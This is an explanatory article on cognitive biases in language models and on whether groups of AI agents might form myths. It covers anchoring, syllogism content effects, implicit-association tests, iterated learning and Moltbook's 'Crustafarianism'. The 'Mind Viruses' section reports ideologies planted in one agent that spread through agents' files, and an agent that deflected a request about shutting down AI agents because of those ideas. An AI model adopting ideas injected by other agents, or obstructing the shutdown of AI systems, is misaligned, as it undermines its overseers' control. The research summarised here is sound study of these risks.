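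Imperatrice and colleagues found weak anchoring in Jev. They told it the total of two dice before asking it to suggest a sentence for shoplifting. Its average sentence was 0.30 months longer after a total of 9 than after a total of 3. In an experiment with legal professionals, the same two totals had produced a difference of 2.53 months.

Newer general-purpose models do well on some fresh questions too. When a new scenario set out the numbers clearly, all the models Jhang tested combined a base rate with a test's accuracy almost perfectly. The small models did worse on follow-up problems that described the situation in prose. Qwen3-8B was off by about 30 percentage points on average when it answered directly, although there were only four of these problems. Jhang also cites a study by Imannezhad and others in which GPT-5 made conjunction errors in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5%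 for people.

In one case the newer models erred in the opposite direction from people. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that the outcome had been more predictable than it was. Jhang told models an outcome, asked them to set it aside, and asked how likely it had seemed beforehand. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a lower probability than when they had not been told it. They may have overcorrected for hindsight bias, but the results do not establish the cause. The questions also came from a public collection that the models could have seen in training.

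### Errors with no close human counterpart

In 2023 McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers much less accurately when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words. A cipher's rules are the same for every message, so the likelihood of the answer should not matter. In a 2024 follow-up, the same group found that o1, an early reasoning model, did much better overall but still had more trouble with unlikely answers.

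A system trained to predict text could make this error if its prior outweighs the evidence. Suppose a model's rough decoding favours the correct string over a similar but more common one by 20 to 1, and the common string is 100 times as frequent in ordinary text. Together these give odds of 5 to 1 for the wrong string. If the model works through the cipher letter by letter and its evidence improves to 10,000 to 1, the odds become 100 to 1 for the right string. This would explain why reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. People also misread unusual words as familiar ones, but a person decoding a message with pencil and paper would make few such mistakes.

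Models also confuse old information with new. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites research in which earlier information interfered with models' ability to find later updates, much more than it does in people. For example, a model might read a long medical record containing many of a patient's blood pressure readings and report an old one as the latest.

The order of the options also has a large effect on models' answers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three models from 2024 chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with the 37% expected by chance. Jev still showed an order effect in autumn 2026. When asked to choose between eliminating one risk and reducing total harm by more, it chose the larger reduction 99.6% of the time with the options in one order and 65.6% in the other.

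People are also sensitive to order, but Song and colleagues point to a cause specific to the design of language models. A standard model processes each part of a text using only what came before that part. This treats early and late text differently whatever the training data contain, so it could produce order effects that the model did not copy from people.

### Are stronger models' errors systematic or random?

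A bias is a consistent error, but a model can also fail by giving a different wrong answer each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by asking models the same questions at least 30 times and applying the bias-variance decomposition to the answers. They call the random share of the error "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance).

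One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But even on the same question, errors were more random in the longer half of the answers than in the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

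Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

A model can become more reliable even as the random share of its error grows. Suppose the true answer is 100 and a weak model's answers average 110 with a standard deviation of 10. Its squared bias and its variance are both 100, so half of its error is random. A stronger model's answers average 104 with a standard deviation of 8, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 64. Both parts of the error have shrunk, but the random share has risen to 80%.

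Averaging several answers reduces only the random part of the error. With 16 independent answers from the stronger model, the variance falls from 64 to 4, but the squared bias stays at 16. The error that remains after averaging is the part that could match a human bias, but Hägele and colleagues did not test whether it does. They count any consistent error as "bias", including errors that no human would make, and they did not use the classic tests of judgment.

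### What corrects a bias?

Models gave modestly more rational answers about both preferences and beliefs when Bini and colleagues asked them to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility theory. The researchers tried to strengthen the instruction by adding useful information, but this did not work.

Other instructions reduce some biases but worsen others. Knipper and colleagues found that adding detail to the question reduced the share of answers showing availability bias from 28% to 13%, but raised overattribution (explaining behaviour by someone's character instead of their situation) from 33% to 46%. Huang and colleagues found that prompts designed to reduce bias made answers to opinion questions depend much less on the order of the options, but lowered accuracy on questions about judgment by 4.4%.

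Kraishan tried a simpler remedy for anchoring by having the model restate every number in the question before answering. The bias fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of its original size, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Even a small drop is surprising, since repeating a number could easily have made it more prominent.

Averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy. Jhang asked models for five weighted estimates in a single answer and compared their weighted average with a direct answer. This cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. The clearest effect in the study's main tests was an increase of about 11 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b's average error when it was asked for five estimates of whether an event had happened after learning that it had.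 The model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, so the estimates are not independent and any bias in the first can carry over to the rest.

Explicit calculation reduced errors on problems with a calculable answer. In Jhang's pilot, which had only four problems per condition, GPT-4o-mini's average error on probability problems was 10.9 percentage points when it answered in prose. Asking for five unordered estimates raised the error to 19.3 points, while having the model write out the base rate, the effect of the evidence and the final estimate lowered it to 6.4. Short, explicit arithmetic also helped in a later, larger test, bringing errors close to the minimum.

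A calculator or a short program should remove the remaining arithmetic errors, but the model still has to choose the right numbers. In the taxi problem, a program given both the base rate and the witness's accuracy will return the right answer, 41%. If the model enters even odds instead of the base rate, the program will return 80%, the usual human mistake. Tools also cannot determine how much a loss should matter, and they help less with anchoring when there is no formula for the answer.

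Developers can also reduce bias by changing a model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues found patterns of activity associated with biased answers and subtracted them while the model was running, which cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama-3.3-70B kept almost all of its other abilities, but Qwen2.5-72B's scores on other tests fell by up to 19 percentage points when the researchers targeted judgment biases.

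## How do machine intuitions compare with human ones?

An answer that a language model gives immediately, without writing out any working, is the closest thing it has to an intuition. Reasoning models usually write some working first, so researchers look instead at whether a model writes less of it for one judgment than for the opposite one. Psychologists do something similar when they measure how quickly people link flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones.

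Reasoning models may also make a quick guess that they do not write down. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models form a preliminary answer as soon as they are given a problem, and tend to reason for longer than necessary when their later steps conflict with that answer.

Psychologists often divide human thinking into a fast, automatic "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". These labels are only an analogy when applied to language models. They describe how a model answered, but they do not show that it has two systems or works like a brain. A standard model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token, however difficult the token is, and the same network produces both the immediate answer and every step of the written working.

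### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, then

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10,

so 2b = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer subtracts the difference from the total but forgets to halve the result.

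This puzzle is from the cognitive reflection test, a set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. In another problem, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. It covers half the lake on day 47, though the obvious answer is day 24.

For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski prepared 150 new versions of such problems. They gave the problems to OpenAI's models and to 455 people, each of whom saw a few. They later extended the study to GPT-4. The table shows how some of the models did.

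| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest models rarely made the intuitive error because they did not understand the questions well enough to pick out the right numbers and combine them in the tempting way. Intuitive errors therefore became more common as the models grew, and GPT-3-davinci-003 made them more often than humans did. The errors then became rare in ChatGPT-3.5 and disappeared in ChatGPT-4. Size alone probably does not explain the drop, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further tuning davinci-003.

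Most of the ChatGPT answers included written working, but this only partly explains the improvement. When told to give the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4 still got 88% right and made the intuitive error only 10% of the time, and ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. Written working also did not guarantee a right answer. Telling davinci-003 to use algebra cut its intuitive errors from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often did the algebra badly.

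### Did the models just know the puzzles?

The new versions had different objects and numbers, so a model could not solve them by repeating the famous answer of 5 cents. But they kept the structure of the originals, and a model that had learned to subtract and then halve would solve every bat-and-ball problem without reasoning about prices.

Hagendorff and colleagues showed how easily a model can learn such a rule. They put solved examples before each question and measured davinci-003's accuracy. On bat-and-ball problems, it rose from 0% to about 78% after 30 examples. On another type, in which the right answer repeats a number from the question, two examples raised accuracy from 2% to 92%. The researchers think OpenAI's training probably exposed the ChatGPT models to enough similar problems for them to answer intuitively.

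That explanation works less well for a second set of 50 questions, each with a hidden mistake, as in a question about where on their bodies whales have their gills. These questions vary too much for a single rule, yet ChatGPT-4 identified the mistake in 88% of them, compared with 26% for people.

A stricter test would make the tempting answer correct. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that answered 5 cents would be responding to the familiar wording, like the models that reported illusions in Ullman's altered pictures. The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, so its main value now is historical. It shows that a humanlike error can appear as models improve, then disappear as they improve further.

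### When a believable conclusion makes an argument look valid

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give this example:

All students read.

Some people who read also write essays.

Therefore some students write essays.

The argument is invalid because the readers who write essays might not include any students, but people often accept it anyway. They are much less likely to accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays" and the conclusion becomes "some students are professors". This is belief bias again, one of several content effects, in which a problem's subject matter affects how people judge its logic. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time when the conclusion was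 believable.

Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. People and all five models judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. Problems that people found harder also tended to be harder for the models. On an easier task, such as working out what follows "If puddles are bigger than seas", the content had no significant effect on the accuracy of people or models.

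People and models differed more on the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you should turn over the D and the 7, since a D behind the 7 would break it. People tend to choose the D and the 3, the two cards the rule mentions. People and most of the models did better when the rule was realistic, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. But the models made the human mistake less often than people did, and were more likely to choose a card like the F, which cannot break the rule.

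*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) found content effects in ten newer models and measured how much they shrank when the models wrote out their reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models.

| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, with working | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, with working |
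|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The size of the content effect here is the average of the differences that believability made for valid and invalid arguments. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, these differences were 39 and 31 percentage points, an average of 35. When it worked through the arguments first, the effect fell to about 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, working through them first reduced the effect from 21 points to less than 2.

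The models' errors still did not closely match human ones. Evans's participants mostly erred by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When answering immediately, Qwen3-14B accepted only 9% of such arguments but rejected 39% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different arguments, but it suggests that a bias in the same direction can produce a different pattern of mistakes.

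Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely mechanism inside the models, which apparently use overlapping signals for whether a statement is true and whether an argument is valid. They took a model's average internal activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted its average activity when it judged them invalid. They did the same for statements it judged true and false. In the two models above, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Adding the "true" pattern while a model was judging an argument could change its answer from invalid to valid.

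This does not settle where the overlap came from. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy people's bad inferences, or that people and models may both learn to rely on content because it usually helps. The second explanation is easy to illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose that 80% of the arguments a reasoner has met with believable conclusions were valid, and that its own check of an argument's logic is right 70% of the time. If the check finds a new argument invalid, the odds that it is really valid are

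(0.8/0.2) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.7 to 1,

so the reasoner does best to ignore its check and accept the argument. If written working makes the check right 95% of the time, the odds fall to about 0.2 to 1 and it should reject the argument. On this account, content effects should shrink as logical skill improves, as they did in these models. The same improvement could also remove a copied bias, however, so it does not favour either explanation.

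Small models still showed a content effect in 2026, meaning that an argument's believability influenced their judgement of whether it was valid. A competition that year tested systems on 960 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), which *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes as balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B. To address this, its system had the model translate each argument into symbols and used a logic program to check validity. The paper also warns that the competition's main score could penalise accurate systems too heavily for a small content effect.

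### Stereotypes that take less working

The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words under different pairings. In one part, for example, they press one key for men's names and career words and another for women's names and family words. The other part reverses the pairings. People are generally faster when the pairings match a stereotype.

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the test by counting reasoning tokens instead of seconds. Each prompt listed the words in every category and gave a rule, such as "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". The model had to categorise a name such as Steve. Lee and Lai ran ten tests on five reasoning models, with 20 wordings of each question. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens in five of the tests, first under the familiar rule and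 then under its reverse.

| Familiar rule | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 64, 126 | 196, 259 | 232, 253 |
| Instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 59, 143 | 190, 244 | 219, 249 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 330, 522 | 222, 230 | 386, 339 |
| Men career, women family | 70, 99 | 177, 209 | 280, 213 |
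| Men science, women arts | 92, 154 | 181, 205 | 230, 183 |

The other two models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, also used more reasoning under the reversed rule in most tests. The effect was largest in o3-mini, which used 53% more tokens on average. Most of the models showed no significant difference in a test that paired mental illness with "temporary" and physical illness with "permanent".

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the usual pattern for flowers and instruments, but the opposite one for race and gender. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely reason. Claude refused 21% of the tasks, nearly all of them about race, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype. o3-mini refused 6% of the tasks, and 85% of its refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype. The token counts leave out refusals. Claude often discussed bias in its reasoning, but this does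 not explain the result well, because it recognised the test more often when the rule went against the stereotype, which is also when it used fewer tokens on race and gender.

The results for flowers and weapons suggest that the method detects any conflict between an instruction and a learned association, not just conflicts involving prejudice. Calling flowers unpleasant is an odd instruction, so a model may use extra tokens to check that it has read the instruction correctly. Dang and colleagues' finding suggests how this could happen, since a first guess based on the usual association would conflict with the rule. But people take the test under time pressure and the models did not, so extra tokens are only loosely comparable to extra seconds.

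These associations probably came from human text. Lee and Lai took their ten tests from a 2017 study by Caliskan and colleagues, which had found the same associations in word representations learned from text. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces such associations in a model's answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a large reduction in GPT and Claude models but no significant one in Gemini and Llama. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant reduction across ten models.

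### Physics learned from video

A machine can also acquire intuitions without human text. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. One part of the network turns the video into an abstract description, and another predicts the description of the hidden parts rather than every pixel in them.

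The researchers borrowed their test from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed the network pairs of videos that were alike except that one broke a physical rule. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. They measured surprise as the distance between the description the network predicted and the description of what actually happened. The network got a pair right if the impossible video produced more surprise, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98%, 66% and 62% on three collections of videos. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the amount of preceding video that gave each system its highest score.

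V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist when hidden and whether they keep their shape. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on tests of whether solid objects can pass through each other, or on collisions. Both V-JEPA and people did worse when the impossible event happened behind another object. Any observer has less information in that case, so this shared weakness can be explained without assuming that V-JEPA learned it from human examples.

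Models did much worse on a harder test. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used videos with more natural lighting, shadows and camera movement. People were right about 96% of the time. A later V-JEPA model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video scored 52%, and a smaller one trained on 472 hours from cameras worn by three young children scored 50%. Su and colleagues suggest that children may learn from connecting what they see with their own movements, as well as from watching.

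### When do intuitions converge?

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2025 Schut and colleagues reported that it had developed chess concepts that grandmasters did not know but could learn. So a machine's intuitions can differ from those of human experts even when both follow the same rules. At least some of the difference came from what people had not yet discovered rather than from a limit on what they can understand.

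V-JEPA's training favours human intuitions more strongly than AlphaZero's does. Objects that pass out of sight nearly always continue to exist, so any system that has to predict what happens next is likely to learn to expect this. Chess allows many styles of play, and human players have explored only some of them. AlphaZero learns by playing enormous numbers of games against itself, so nothing in its training confines it to the styles humans have tried.

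A learner's inductive biases, which lead it to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, matter more when experience leaves several answers open. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a learner who is told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to suggest another valid string. One learner might think of counting and suggest "3,4 -> 5", while another might reuse the same characters and suggest "3,4 -> 3", and the original string does not show which is right.

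More data can bring learners with different starting beliefs to agree, but only if it fits one possibility better than another. Suppose one learner thinks rule A is 100 times as likely as rule B, and another thinks the reverse. If each new example is twice as likely under A as under B, ten examples multiply the odds in favour of A by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The first learner's odds become about 100,000 to 1 and the second's about 10 to 1, so both now prefer A. If every example fits both rules equally well, neither learner's odds change, and they will still disagree however many examples they see.

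A network's design and training objective contribute to its inductive biases. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of abstract descriptions, did only slightly better than untrained networks on Garrido and colleagues' tests. This suggests that what a network predicts affects which regularities it learns, although VideoMAEv2 also trained on different videos from the network that predicts abstract descriptions. Babies also seem to start with biases, including a tendency to track objects and look for causes.

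Inductive biases can also come from earlier learning. Griffiths and colleagues note that a pretrained network may generalise from a few examples quite differently from an untrained one. This makes it harder to tell copied errors from independent ones. A language model could be given a puzzle that nobody has written about and still make the human mistake, because it learned from human text which kinds of answer to favour.

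## Could groups of AI agents form myths of their own?

One agent's superstition becomes a myth only if other agents accept it and pass it on. Agents built on language models now have many chances to do this, because they work in teams and exchange messages with other people's agents. They may also be less varied than a group of people, because copies of one model share the same training and so tend to find the same things plausible.

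### How a chain of learners drifts to its prior

Iterated learning means learning from somebody who learned the same thing from somebody else. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains in which each learner uses Bayes' rule to infer a belief from what the previous learner says. They proved that the first learner's belief eventually stops mattering, and that the beliefs in the chain come to reflect only the learners' shared prior. They studied languages, but the mathematics applies to other beliefs too.

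Suppose that some AI agents trained in a simulated world where 80% of remedies work. They start with a prior of 0.8 that a new remedy works and 0.2 that it is useless. The first agent tests one remedy thoroughly and finds that it is useless. It then makes a single remark to the second agent, and any remark has a 70% chance of matching the speaker's belief. The second agent's probability that the remedy works is

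(0.8 × 0.7)/(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90 if it hears "it works", and

(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63 if it hears "it's useless".

Griffiths and Kalish's proof assumes that learners sample from their posterior, which means that an agent with a probability of 0.63 adopts the belief 63% of the time. The second agent hears "it's useless" with probability 0.7, so the chance that it ends up believing in the remedy is

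0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.90 ≈ 0.71.

The third agent has about a 79% chance of believing in the remedy, and the chance then settles at 80% for later agents. An agent whose teacher believes in the remedy has an 18% chance of rejecting it, while an agent whose teacher rejects it has a 71% chance of believing in it. When 80% of agents believe, about 14% of agents switch from their teacher's belief to rejection (0.8 × 0.18) and about 14% switch the other way (0.2 × 0.71), so the share of believers stays the same.

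Nobody lied to these agents, and their prior was accurate. 80% is the right level of confidence for an agent that knows nothing about this remedy. But the first agent did know something about it, and that knowledge disappeared along the chain. More reliable speech only delays the loss. If remarks match the speaker's belief 95% of the time, the second agent has a 21% chance of believing in the remedy, but the eleventh has a 76% chance.

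The result holds only if all the learners have the same prior, each learns from only one teacher, and there is some chance of misunderstanding. If misunderstanding were impossible, the first agent's belief would last forever.

Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome is more complicated when learners always adopt the most probable belief instead of sampling. If remarks were 70% reliable, the group would exaggerate its prior. Every agent after the first would believe in the remedy, because even an agent that heard "it's useless" would still put the probability that it works at 63%. If remarks were 95% reliable, each agent would simply believe what it heard, and the share of agents who believe in the remedy would settle at 50% regardless of the prior.

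Evidence from outside the chain also changes the result. Suppose each agent makes five observations of its own, each with a 70% chance of pointing to the truth, and gives them the same weight as its teacher's remark. The share of believers then settles at about 44% instead of 80%, and more observations would lower it further. Myths should therefore last longest on subjects that agents cannot or do not check.

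In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish and colleagues tested the theory with chains of people. Each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers, and the chains converged on the learners' own biases, as the theory predicted.

### Stories and ideologies passed between language models

Psychologists use a version of the telephone game, called a transmission chain, to find out which parts of a story survive retelling. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) repeated five such experiments with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then gave it each result to shorten again, for three rounds in total. They ran five chains for each experiment.

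ChatGPT kept the kinds of content that people keep. It preserved more details that fitted gender stereotypes than ones that didn't, and more bad events than good ones. It also favoured gossip and warnings of danger. One story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, which could mean he was helping or robbing her. The model mostly turned ambiguous details like this into negative ones, as people do.

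The last experiment used two stories modelled on creation myths. ChatGPT, like people, tended to keep the parts about social relationships, misfortune and biologically impossible events, such as hairs from a character's chin turning into spiders.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute this to the training text, which is full of stories that survived because people liked to repeat them. If they are right, the preference was copied from people. ChatGPT did differ from people in small ways. For example, human chains at first favoured details that broke the stereotypes, but ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the start.

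These chains provide little evidence about how myths form. Most of the change happened in the first step, so a single summary would have shown nearly the same preferences. The model could only remove material, whereas myths usually gain some. Summarising a tale about spiders is also different from claiming that it is true.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used chains of agents to test something closer to the spread of a belief. They planted an ideology in one agent, which exchanged messages with a second agent, which later met a third, and so on for up to ten steps. The software erased each agent's conversation between meetings, so an idea survived only if the agent had written it into its own files. The planted ideologies included concern for the welfare of whales or of AI systems, and belief in the supremacy of AI or of a particular country.

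Many of the ideologies changed as agents retold them. A message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and became a pledge that each agent would treat the next one as real. A message about dependence on American technology became one about the agents' own type of computer and operating system. In some chains, the original ideology faded while the message kept spreading just as well. Papadopoulos and colleagues also produced some messages that stayed mostly intact over long chains, but found this difficult.

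They report that messages often became more palatable to the agents with retelling, which is roughly what iterated learning predicts. But the agents had started with a standard file of instructions about being helpful, and the planted ideas tended to merge with it. Some of the drift was therefore towards these instructions rather than towards a prior from training.

The study also tested whether the ideas affected what agents did later. The researchers asked one agent for advice on shutting down some outdated AI agents. It replied that it was the wrong one to ask because it had just read files about minds that had agreed to value each other. An idea from another agent had changed its response to a practical request, which is better evidence of belief than a speech about the idea would be. However, the agent was relying on notes it had read moments before.

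A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the other agent to remove the idea from its files. Susceptibility varied widely between models, and more capable models were not reliably less susceptible.

### Conventions that nobody chose

In the chains above, people supplied the story or the ideology. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether a group of agents could settle on a convention without being given one. In each round of their game, two randomly chosen agents from a group of 24 each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see only their own last five rounds, and their instructions did not mention a group.

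The whole group came to use one letter with all four models tested, including Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. But groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when agents showed no significant preference in their first round.

The researchers traced this bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, statistically indistinguishable from half, but about 56% of the time by their third. The shift came from how they reacted to failure. After failing with M and then with Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then with M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. Since agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just worked, each success with M made M more common.

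Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that individual agents do not have. It might be more accurate to say that each agent had a bias that a test without any history could not detect. Either way, testing agents one at a time on a first question would have missed it.

The researchers also overturned established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2%, in Llama 3 groups that had agreed on the less favoured letter, to 67% in some Llama 2 groups. Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without any such agents.

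Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised a well-known type of game and recalled how it ends. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified the game as a coordination game, recommended repeating a successful move, and predicted that the players would quickly agree.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models thought they were facing a single opponent. If each pair had stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised script also would not explain why a small minority could change the outcome.

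The reply is convincing about the group's behaviour, since no textbook contains a rule that M should beat Q. But the result may still depend on human text, because each agent's reactions come from a model trained on it. The convention is also not a myth, because using M is neither true nor false, and an agent that expects others to use M is right.

### Can a pointless rule be useful?

Many human taboos seem to have no practical purpose. Köster and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that such a rule can still help a group. They trained agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, so the agents had no human text to copy. The agents gathered berries in a simulated world. One kind was poisonous, but the poison acted after a delay, so it was hard for agents to learn to avoid it. A taboo on the poisonous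 berries solved this problem because agents could punish anyone who had broken it.

In some groups the taboo also covered a harmless kind of berry. Agents in these groups learned to enforce and obey the useful rule sooner, because the extra taboo gave them more violations to punish and therefore more practice at both.

This is a reason a group of artificial agents might benefit from keeping a rule that looks irrational. But the agents did not invent the taboo, because the researchers had built it into the world. They also didn't need any false belief about the harmless berry, since an agent that learned "eating this gets me punished" had learned something true. A myth would require a further claim, such as that the berry itself makes agents ill.

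### Crustafarianism

The best-known case of an apparent AI religion comes from Moltbook, which *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes as a discussion site modelled on Reddit and open only to AI agents. It launched in late January 2026. Moltbook at one point claimed on its homepage to have more than 2.8 million agents, though Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number interacting there at its peak in the tens of thousands. Many of the agents also worked as assistants or programmers for people.

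*Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early analysis of the site, sorted posts into topics by their wording. Within days, several topics had religious keywords such as "eternal prompt", "infinite context", "covenant" and "amen". The agents called the religion Crustafarianism, and wrote sermons, testimonies and arguments about doctrine. The analysis leaves open whether the religious language came from the agents' prompts, their influence on one another, or both.

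Agents certainly produced and shared religious text, but it is much less clear how much of it they came up with themselves. Somebody set up each agent and could tell it what to write about, and a person who read about Crustafarianism could tell their own agent to join. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), based on interviews with Moltbook users, found that they mostly influenced their agents by giving them material, direction and limits, rather than by controlling individual posts. A sermon might therefore be an agent's own wording of its owner's idea. One user's agent described its arrangement with the user as "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". The study cautions that such descriptions also reflect how users had set up their agents to talk about the relationship.

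Even a religion that began without any prompting could be an imitation, because the models were trained on scriptures, sermons and jokes about religion. The name Crustafarianism resembles Pastafarianism, a parody religion from 2005. A model given a sermon-like post is likely to continue in that style, just as it would continue a detective story.

Papadopoulos and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. When they asked a language model to write messages that would spread an idea among agents, 96% of the first drafts mentioned consciousness or persistence, whatever the idea was. The figure was 99% among messages that later proved good at spreading, so the theme was already common before any selection for success. The wording of the request was partly responsible, since removing certain hints lowered the figure to 53%. But almost every other model they tried also associated spreading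 ideas with such themes. These themes helped ideas spread somewhat, but other messages spread well without them.

Researchers who tried to reproduce the spread of an idea on such a site also failed at first. On a local copy of Moltbook, agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. When an agent did take it up, its posts about it were too weak to convince other agents. The researchers succeeded only partly, and only by adding a program that rewrote an agent's instructions directly. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread self-copying ideas, but no evidence that any had been very successful. Crustafarianism may still have spread from agent to agent, but these findings make it more plausible that many owners prompted their agents independently.

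### Claude models talking to each other

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's testing, Anthropic described pairs of Claude models whose conversations drifted into spiritual talk. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that these conversations focused on consciousness and resonance, much like the messages in their own experiments.

A slight shared tendency could produce this drift. If each reply contained 10% more spiritual language than the message it answered, the 30th reply would contain about 17 times as much as the opening message. A human partner would probably change the subject, but another copy of the same model has the same tendency. This resembles iterated learning, except that both copies can still read the whole conversation.

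If many separate pairs of models arrive at the same theme, that is weak evidence that the theme spread from one pair to another, because the simplest explanation is that all the pairs started with the same model. Two models that write about cosmic unity may also be continuing a style, and nothing in such a conversation would require them to act on what they had written.

### What would count as an independent myth?

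A myth must be a false or unsupported belief, not just a popular text. We can reasonably infer an AI agent's beliefs from its decisions. If an agent writes that erased memories return to a sacred shell, it may be telling a story, but if it then fails to back up its owner's files because it expects any lost files to return, it is treating the claim as true.

Independence is a stricter requirement. The claim should not come from an owner's prompt or from the researchers, and the agents should not have learned it, or the habit of inventing such claims, from human text. The table applies these tests to the cases above.

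| Case | False or unsupported claim? | Affects decisions outside the story or game? | Independent of human text and instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's retold stories | Only within the story | Not tested | No |
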